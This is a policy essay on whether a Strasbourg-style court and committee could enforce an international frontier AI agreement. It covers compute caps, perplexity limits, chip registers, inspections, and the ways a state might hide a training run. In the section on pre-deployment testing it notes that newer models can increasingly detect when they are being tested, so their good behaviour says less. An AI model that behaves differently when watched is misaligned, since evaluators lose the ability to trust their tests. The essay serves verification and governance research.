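# Court judgments, compensation and a committee of ministers: could the Strasbourg system of enforcement police agreements on frontier AI?

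## The Strasbourg system and the AI commitments it might be asked to enforce

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty, signed in Rome in 1950, in which European states promise to respect basic rights such as life, liberty, a fair trial and private life. It binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation that is older than the European Union and separate from it. Russia was a 47th member until the others expelled it in March 2022. Many treaties contain similar promises, but the Convention is unusual in how it enforces them. When a state breaks one, the European Court of Human Rights (the Court) hears the complaint and gives a judgment that binds the state, often with an order to pay the injured person. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, then supervises the state until it has done what the judgment requires, which can take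 years.

Governments have begun to talk about limits on the most capable AI systems, or frontier AI. A frontier AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or sets conditions on training or deploying those systems, will have to settle who checks that the parties comply and what happens when one does not. Could a body modelled on the Strasbourg system do that job, with judges to rule on breaches and a committee of governments to make sure the rulings are carried out? The question matters most to the people who must draft the agreement's compliance chapter and those who must judge whether a draft would work. No such body exists for AI, and one could fail at several points: the breach might go undetected, the wrong party might answer for it, the judgment might come too late, the money might be too small to matter, or the guilty state might refuse to comply.

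### The Court and the Committee of Ministers

The Court has one judge for each member state. Article 33 of the Convention lets one state bring a case against another. Article 34 lets a person, a group or a non-governmental organisation bring a case against a state if they claim to be victims of the breach themselves and have first tried the domestic courts. Nearly all cases are brought under Article 34. The respondent is always a state, so nobody can sue a company in Strasbourg, though a victim can sue a state for failing to control one.

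Under Article 41, the Court may order a state to pay the injured person "just satisfaction" where the state's own law cannot fully repair the harm. This payment compensates the victim, and the Court does not fine states. The judges sometimes decide that their finding of a violation is satisfaction enough.

Article 46 connects the two layers. Its first paragraph commits states to abide by final judgments in cases to which they are parties, and its second sends every final judgment to the Committee of Ministers for supervision. Lawyers call everything a state must do to comply "execution". *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), from the UK's Ministry of Justice, divides execution into three parts. The state pays any just satisfaction. It takes individual measures to put the person who won the case back, as far as possible, where they would have been without the violation, for example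 by releasing them from prison or giving them a new trial. It also takes general measures, which are changes to law or practice that stop the same violation from happening to someone else. If a state will not comply, a later paragraph of Article 46 lets the Committee ask the Court whether the state has failed in its duty, a procedure known as infringement proceedings.

The Committee of Ministers formally consists of 46 foreign ministers, but their deputies, who are ambassadors stationed in Strasbourg, do the work. They do it mainly at four regular meetings a year, as the Council of Europe's *Rules and working methods of the Committee of Ministers* sets out. The deputies are not neutral, because each speaks for a government that has, or may soon have, cases of its own on the list. A secretariat, the Department for the Execution of Judgments, examines the cases in detail, corresponds with governments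 and advises the Committee on whether a state has done enough. The Committee closed 949 cases in 2025 and still had 3,889 open against member states at the end of the year, according to the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026).

The Court mostly confines itself to deciding whether a state broke the Convention, and leaves the state to choose the remedy. Someone then has to judge whether that remedy is adequate, which depends partly on the law and partly on what a parliament will pass and a treasury will fund. Judges are poorly placed to negotiate over such things, so the task falls to the diplomats of the Committee of Ministers. They are experienced negotiators, but they also have to keep working with the government they are pressing.

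### An ordinary case, step by step

John Catt, a pacifist born in 1925, went to a lot of demonstrations. Some were organised by Smash EDO, which campaigned against an arms manufacturer in Brighton and whose protests involved disorder and crime. Catt had no criminal record and nobody considered him a danger, but the police still recorded his attendance in what they called a domestic extremism database. In 2010 he asked them to delete the entries, and they refused. After a review in 2012 they removed the records that were mainly about him but kept those that mentioned him in passing.

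Catt challenged this in the UK courts and lost. The Supreme Court ruled against him by four votes to one in March 2015, according to *Catt v the United Kingdom*, an account by Privacy International, a campaign group that later intervened in the case in Strasbourg. It considered the intrusion minor and the periodic reviews of the data a sufficient safeguard. After exhausting his UK appeals, Catt applied to Strasbourg. Of the 26,326 applications against the UK that reached a judge or panel there between 1959 and the end of 2024, the Strasbourg court rejected or struck out 24,053, according to Ministry of Justice figures.

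Catt won on a fairly narrow point. The Court accepted that the police had good reason to collect the information, since Smash EDO was known to be violent, but objected to their keeping it. Catt posed no threat, and the entries revealed his political opinions, which need stronger protection than most data. The only safeguard was a rule that police would hold the data for at least six years and then review it, and the Court did not think anyone had applied it meaningfully. The government also argued that finding and deleting every mention of him would be too burdensome. The Court rejected this because accepting such an excuse would open a route to further violations.

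The judgment became final on 24 April 2019, and execution began. Exactly six months later, the UK government filed its *Action Plan Catt v the United Kingdom* (2019). An action plan is a state's written account of what it has done and will do to execute a judgment, with a timetable. In UK cases, the department responsible for the subject leads the execution, the Ministry of Justice coordinates, and the UK's delegation in Strasbourg presents the results to the Committee.

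The state completed the easy parts quickly. It paid Catt the €27,000 that the Court had awarded for his costs and expenses. Police staff searched the databases for his name and had deleted the remaining references by 4 October 2019, according to the UK Government's *Action Report Catt v the United Kingdom* (2025), in which the government argued that it had finished carrying out the judgment. One copy of the old database survives because a public inquiry into undercover policing needs it, and fewer than 20 people can open it.

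The general measures took about six years. The police moved the data into a single national system, where a team of assessors decides whether each record is relevant, necessary and proportionate before it is added. Every record is reviewed after six, seven or ten years, depending on its category. A new code of practice on police information went before Parliament in July 2023. Part of the delay probably came from the number of organisations involved, since the UK has 48 civilian police forces and three administrations issue guidance on what the forces may keep. In its April 2025 action report, the government told the Committee that it knew of no similar case since the judgment.

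A case ends when the Committee adopts a final resolution. The Ministry of Justice still listed *Catt* among the judgments under supervision in December 2025, so a Hungarian case on a similar subject better illustrates this last step. In *L.B. v. Hungary*, the tax authority had published a man's name and home address in a list of tax debtors on its website in 2014. The Court found in 2023 that this violated his right to private life. The authority then removed his address from its website and archives. Parliament changed the law so that, from January 2024, the list covers only taxpayers who carry on a business and owe more than 100 million forints, and gives no home addresses. The Council of Europe reports that the Committee accepted these measures as sufficient and closed the case in 2025.

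Both men had several advantages. Each could show that the state held or had published something about him, and the state did not deny it. Each had a personal grievance and therefore a right to complain. An official could largely undo the harm by deleting a record. The supervision relied mostly on the state's own written account of what it had done. That is tolerable when a government has little to gain by lying, as with the contents of a police database, but a state that had let a company train a forbidden AI model might have a strong reason to lie.

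### Training, deployment and compute

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to run, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make successful approaches more likely.

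Compute here means the number of calculations used to train a model, which engineers can count, though people also use the word for the chips that do the calculating. A compute cap limits how many calculations a developer may use to train one model. Negotiators find the measure attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because a very large amount of compute requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of calculations, so a cap that holds capability down one year may hold it down less the next.

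Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A company might offer it to the public over the internet, sell access to other firms, publish the file for anyone to copy, or use the model only in its own offices. An agreement that omits internal use will leave a large gap, since a company can run a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it. The difference between training and deployment matters for enforcement. Deployment usually continues over time, and a company that has deployed a model unlawfully can switch it off, unless it has published the file, because nobody can recall the copies. A breach of a training limit is over once the training run ends, and by then the forbidden model exists.

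Suppose State A has joined an agreement with a compute cap of 10^27 operations, and Company B, based in State A, trains a model with 3 × 10^27. B has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^20 operations a second, so they reach the cap after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. B lets them run for 347 days. Nothing visible changes on day 116. The same chips in the same building go on drawing the same power, as they would if B were training several smaller, lawful models. With 300,000 chips, B could have finished the whole run in 116 days.

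Unlike the breach in John Catt's case, the excess calculations have injured nobody in particular, and perhaps never will. The parties to the agreement would presumably still regard them as a serious breach, because they feared the model's existence and what might follow from it.

### What states have promised about frontier AI so far

The Council of Europe itself is the obvious place to look for a real version of State A's promise. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and non-member states including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel. Its parties undertake to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy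 and the rule of law. This includes assessing risks, documenting systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and giving those people a way to complain.

The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026, separate notice). In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only the EU's ratification. Even if four more signatories, three of them Council of Europe members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would delay its entry into force until 1 April 2027. China has not signed. The United States and the United Kingdom have, but a state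 that signs without ratifying is obliged to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

The Framework Convention would almost certainly not cover Company B, even if it were in force. Article 3, reprinted with the rest of the treaty in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), excludes national defence altogether. Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is excluded too, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run is research and development on a system that nobody can use yet. A lawyer might argue that training a sufficiently dangerous model meets the exception, but the figure of 3 × 10^27 would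 not support the argument, because the treaty contains no cap of any kind. The closest provision requires each party to consider whether certain *uses* of AI call for a ban or a moratorium.

Frontier AI developers are private companies, which raises a further problem. Each party can choose to apply the treaty's obligations to companies directly or to take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations directly, and Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through its own AI Act.

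Government representatives will meet periodically in a Conference of the Parties to consult, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the treaty requires must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. The treaty creates no court, so a committee would have no judgments or compensation awards to enforce.

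The Council of Europe thus wrote an AI treaty that gives its own human rights court no role. This is decent evidence that the governments involved were ready to accept little outside enforcement on AI in 2024, but it shouldn't be overread. A framework treaty sets out general principles, and the preamble expressly allows for further instruments on specific issues, one of which could in theory create a tribunal. The Court also keeps its ordinary jurisdiction over AI that violates Convention rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it ruled against the use of facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester.

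The EU's AI Act is binding and carries penalties, but it is the law of one bloc, not an agreement between rivals, and it does not cap training either. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties of testing, reporting and security on the developer. Company B's model, trained with 300 times that many operations, would be lawful in the EU if B carried out those duties.

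The other international arrangements on AI are less binding. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss the subject but cannot bind anyone. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish the risk thresholds at which they would hold a model back. Those promises concern frontier training and deployment quite directly, but they are voluntary, and companies, not states, made them.

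The United States and China matter more to an agreement on frontier AI than any other pair of states, because most of the leading developers are in one or the other. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further, saying that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that into a written statement after the talks,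 according to Voice of America (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, or forbids training a model of any particular kind. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, some with enforcement bodies, but no state has signed one.

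## Defining a breach and finding out that it happened

The Strasbourg judges apply short, general phrases, such as the right to respect for private life, and governments know roughly what these require because the judges have been explaining them for more than sixty years. A frontier AI agreement would start with no case law, so its drafters would have to spell out states' obligations in much more detail. They would also have to decide how to detect breaches, a task the Convention mostly leaves to victims.

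Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A lease that requires thirty days' notice sets a rule, and it is easy to check whether the tenant broke it. If the lease instead requires reasonable notice, it sets a standard, and the parties may not know what that means until a judge decides. Courts can apply rules quickly and predictably, but a party can often follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Standards are harder to evade but take longer to apply. Commitments on frontier AI can take either form, and those closest to what governments fear tend to be standards.

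### Four commitments

A compute cap is the limit on training that works most like a clear rule, because a judge only has to compare two numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals contain a strict limit on training compute, but they disagree by a factor of a thousand about where the danger starts, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

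Even a numerical cap needs definitions. If it covers only the first stage of training, a developer can use large amounts of computation in the later stages, so one of the four proposals caps those separately, at 10^23 operations. Drafters must also decide whether to count failed runs and the operations another model used to generate training material. The hardest term to define may be "a single model". Company B could train a model with 10^27 operations, save the file, register a "new" model that starts from it, train that with another 10^27, and then repeat the process. Each of the three registered models would respect the cap, but the last would have taken 3 × 10^27 operations in total. Drafters who anticipate this can prevent it by counting the operations used to train a model and every earlier model it was built from.

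A compute cap goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that pushed the frontier forward. McCandlish added that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some strong models and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a cap of 10^27 would not have restricted some of the best models in the world.

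A duty to register training runs is clearer still. Suppose State A must enter every run above 10^25 operations in an international register before it begins. The judge has to decide only whether the entry exists and whether it is true. The EU's AI Act contains a domestic version, under which a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold or learning that it will. A registration duty needs little updating, because only the triggering size has to be revised. It also makes concealment itself a breach, so inspectors who find an unregistered run halfway through don't have to prove how large it would have become. Drafters can make obstruction a breach too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests defining a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation, and notes that in nuclear non-proliferation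 others may presume from such a refusal that the state is hiding something worse. The obvious weakness of registration is that State B could register a run of 3 × 10^27 operations and carry on, unless the agreement also had a cap.

A duty to test before deployment mixes the two forms. Dates will show whether B ran a test before it released the model, but experts will disagree about whether the test was good enough, and the answer will change as models improve. Developers design tests for the dangers they know about, and newer models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative. The Strasbourg judges would probably look at procedure, as they did with the police database in *Catt*, where they asked whether anyone had applied the safeguard meaningfully. An AI tribunal could ask whether somebody independent of B ran the test, whether they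 tested the same model that B released, and whether B acted on the results. Judges can answer those questions without knowing much about machine learning, but a state could satisfy them on every point and still release a dangerous model if the test was poor.

The last option is to limit capability itself, which is what governments care about. Operations and paperwork are only proxies for it. Until recently a capability limit looked unworkable as law, because developers had no shared measure of capability and the popular tests kept becoming too easy, but OpenAI has since suggested a measure.

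### The perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit before proving that adequate safeguards are in place. They chose perplexity as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which also published OpenAI's own scores, at some commercial cost.

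Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers who agree to a perplexity limit promise not to go below it.

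Under the "common limits" that OpenAI proposes, developers would promise not to cross a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of about 0.90. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o gave the right token a typical probability of about 41%. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

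A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train will use fewer operations, so a compute count will not reflect the improvement, but the model's perplexity will still fall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment making this point from a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Perplexity is also a number, which makes it easier for a judge to apply.

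A model's measured loss depends on how the text is divided, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 600. If one splits the passage into 600 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75, and a judge who compared those figures would see a large difference in ability where there was none. Dividing by characters instead would fix this. The loss also depends on the test text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured its models on held-out data from its own codebase, which outsiders cannot use to check a rival. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,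 think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

They are more worried about cheating. A model that gives the letter Z no chance of ever appearing has infinite perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable. That trick is obvious, but a developer could find subtler ones, such as training on data that worsens the score without making the model less capable. To catch those, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what its developer hid. Some cases may have no right answer. A company that switches to a different training objective for good technical reasons might also worsen its score, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as evasion. Applying the rule would therefore take a good deal of judgment, even though the rule itself is clear. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal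 if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and observe that Pachocki did not name one. The OpenAI post of 30 November left even more open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement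 learning, which may be the riskier way to gain capability.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss floor of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3.

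That gap will probably widen. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as the frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at best halve the speed of progress. The drafter also has little time to choose the limit. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A floor set 0.1 below the best current model's loss would have lasted more than four years at the old rate, but would last about eight months at the new one.

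Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely, but each would give a defendant's lawyer more to dispute. A sensible drafter might use perplexity to trigger a state's duty to register and test a model, and reserve outright prohibitions for things that are easier to prove.

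### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why it gets difficult to lower the cap, which would be a natural response to the McCandlish disclosure. They start from the premise that an agreement must keep control of every collection of chips large enough to break it. This requires stopping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding the chips that are already hidden. A policy's enforcement breaking point is the compute threshold, or some equivalent measure, at which the policy stops serving its purpose.

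Monitoring known chips has no obvious point of failure, because inspectors deal with each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also fairly reliable, because very few factories can make them. Enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that needs about a kilowatt, including its supporting equipment.

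| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large plant | High, though good concealment might defeat it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Very low |

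The boundary at 10,000 rests mainly on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

These sizes are easy to convert into caps. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations. Governments could accept that risk. Under a cap of 10^25, the same site would break the limit in 29 days, and a site with only 1,000 chips, which would look like a supermarket from above, would break it in less than ten months. A cap of 10^27 is therefore enforceable but would not restrict most of Anthropic's 2026 models, whereas a cap low enough to restrict them would be near or below the level at which hidden sites could break it undetected. Better algorithms will make this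 problem worse every year, so drafters have to consider detection when they choose the cap.

### How Strasbourg learns the facts

The Court has no permanent inspectors. An applicant submits a complaint with whatever documents they have, and the government replies with its own. The judges mostly work from these two files and the findings of the domestic courts. Article 38 of the Convention allows the Court to investigate and obliges states to help, but the judges seldom travel to take evidence. The Committee of Ministers depends on the state's action plans and reports, and on submissions from outside bodies such as campaign groups.

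This is a cheap way to monitor 46 states, because it relies on complaints from hundreds of millions of potential victims rather than on paid inspectors. It works for ordinary violations because victims like John Catt notice the wrong and have a reason to pursue it for years.

The Court can also establish some facts despite secrecy. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the facial recognition case, the applicant could not prove that the police had used the technology, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The Court accepted that they had, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly. The Court went much further in *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014). The CIA had held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri in a secret prison in Poland in 2002 and 2003, and the Polish government would not hand over the documents the Court asked for. The judges established what had happened from flight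 records, declassified American papers, earlier inquiries and expert witnesses. They ruled against Poland and found that withholding the documents was a further breach.

A tribunal could reason about a training run in much the same way, using electricity bills and chip deliveries in place of flight records. But the judgment came eleven years after al-Nashiri left Poland, and it depended on years of work by journalists and investigators. It also required a complainant, and al-Nashiri knew he had been imprisoned and had lawyers to bring his case. Nobody is in that position with Company B's run, because the people who know about it work for B or for State A, and the people it endangers have no way to tell that anything has happened. A court that relied on complaints would never receive one, and the lack of complaints would look like compliance.

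The Council of Europe has faced a similar problem before. Prisoners often cannot complain safely, so a separate treaty of 1987 set up a committee for the prevention of torture, whose members can enter any place of detention in a member state. Its reports are confidential unless the state agrees to publish them, but it may make a public statement about a state that won't cooperate. An AI agreement would need something like this committee at least as much as it would need a court to decide cases.

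### Catching Company B

Company B's run took 347 days on 100,000 chips. If B wanted the model in 120 days, or about 1.04 × 10^7 seconds, it would need 2.9 × 10^20 operations a second to perform the same 3 × 10^27 operations. At 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, that would take about 290,000 chips. The run would pass the cap of 10^27 operations on day 40.

At a kilowatt each the chips draw 290 megawatts, and probably more, because a chip that fast is more powerful than an H100. On a single site, this is 29 times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The seller also has a record of the chips, the electricity company has a large new customer, and planning officials have approved a large building. State A would be foolish to deny that the cluster exists, and would say instead that B uses it to serve customers and to train several smaller, lawful models. Outsiders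 can therefore establish B's capacity easily, and the dispute will be about how B used it. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared avoid part of this dispute by also limiting speed, to 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second. B's cluster would exceed either limit even if it trained nothing.

Inspectors would begin with chip records. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, so a register could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building. The register would be weakest on chips that buyers already have. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for, which is more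 than three times as many as B needs.

The next step is an inspection visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple version that states could start at once, in which inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but it does need State A's permission, and it can't show what the chips are doing.

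Inspectors can find that out by accounting for the chips' time. B's cluster provides about 34.7 million chip-days over 120 days, and a model at the cap would use 11.6 million, so B has to explain the other 23 million. It hands over a log of everything the chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust to check the results. Power meters in the building give an independent estimate of how hard the chips were working. If the declared work doesn't fill the time available, B has hidden something. However, B might invent work that passes the sample check, and nobody has yet built a computer that the United States and China would both trust for this purpose.

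The chips themselves could keep the log. Each chip would run only approved system software, record traces of its activity and sign the record with a secret key. It could also confirm roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places, because the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. But if State A's engineers extracted the key, they could forge both the record and the location. States would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and might have to replace many chips already in use.

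Network monitoring avoids some of that. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange their adjustments to it, while chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. A device on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with what B declared. Scher and Thiergart favour a blunter method, which is to restrict the connections. Chips would be placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. That would be enough for answering questions but not for sharing a large training run. B's cluster would be split into about 2,270 groups that could not work together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart thought this needed only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had reconnected the cables.

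People are the least technical source of evidence. Engineers and electricians know things that State A would prefer to keep secret, and inspectors could interview them and compare their answers. Whistleblower programmes could offer them rewards and protection. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, but cannot say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Fewer people will inform on a government willing to jail them for it. Other states' intelligence services would also be watching, and might well learn of the breach first. Their evidence would be difficult for a tribunal to use, because an agency that intercepted State B's messages will not want to explain in public how it did so.

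Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification of these kinds, each able to expose a violation that the others missed. But they admit that many of the devices do not exist yet, and that it will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on chip counts, visits and people.

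### Splitting the run, and protecting secrets

B could make itself much harder to find by dividing the 290,000 chips among 58 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw a little over 5 megawatts, below the level at which satellites can reliably detect it, and B could put the sites in old factories or under other firms' names. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating to look like this, with many modest sites acting as one, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

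Splitting the training among 58 sites creates problems for B. The sites have to exchange updates over long distances, which slows the work and creates traffic that an intelligence service could notice, although researchers keep reducing the amount of data the sites must exchange. B needs 58 power connections and 58 sets of technicians, any of whom might talk. It still has to obtain 290,000 chips, which a good register would make very difficult. B might escape detection if those chips left the factory before the register existed, which is a strong reason to start counting chips now, before governments have agreed on what to limit.

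State A will reasonably object that inspection exposes B's secrets, since a frontier model's file and training methods are both worth stealing. Most designs therefore let inspectors learn as little as possible. A sealed computer that both sides have examined can compare B's logs with B's declaration and report only whether they match. A chip can reveal its region without revealing its address, and a whistleblower can report privately on a narrow list of subjects.

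Secrecy is harder for a court to handle than for an inspector, because a court has to give reasons and let both sides answer the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden material. A tribunal could do the same, but a state that loses a case on evidence it has never seen will not accept the result easily. It would help if inspectors only had to prove facts that reveal little, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran.

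### Nuclear and chemical inspection

Arms control gives some idea of how large the inspectorate would have to be. In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, a little over two for each. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors. By contrast, thirty Americans lived beside a single Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left it.

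An AI inspectorate need not be much larger than the nuclear inspectorate if the cap stays high. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is dated and probably an undercount. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. If the cap were lowered until sites of that size mattered, inspectors would have up to about twenty times as many places to visit as the nuclear agency has, and the smaller sites are also the hardest to find.

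Hiring AI inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors at the lower end of the industry range would cost $50 million a year, which is little compared with the price of one large data centre but would be extraordinary in an international civil service. Inspectors' findings would also be harder to interpret. Finding sarin more or less proves a breach because it has no civilian use, but finding AI chips proves much less, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would also have to revise their procedures every year or two, whereas the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely hold.

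States in large treaties have tended to hand inspection to an institution. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors appear in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties and 4.9% under bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspect each other. An agreement between the United States and China alone might follow the bilateral pattern. A wider agreement would probably need a permanent staff of inspectors, whose findings would be harder for a government to dismiss as hostile propaganda.

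The chemical weapons treaty also lets a member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it suspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members don't demand these inspections when a great power backs the suspect, and in AI the suspect may well be a great power itself. They propose instead that anomalies in the monitoring data automatically trigger site inspections. B's 23 million unexplained chip-days would then be enough to trigger one, and no government would have to accuse State A.

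## Deciding who can complain and who must answer: states and companies

Suppose inspectors visit State A and confirm that Company B trained a model with three times the permitted compute. Somebody has to bring a case, and the agreement's drafters have to decide against whom. In Strasbourg the respondent is always a state. That works well when police officers or tax officials committed the violation, but here a private company ran the chips and holds the forbidden model.

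### Who may bring a case in Strasbourg

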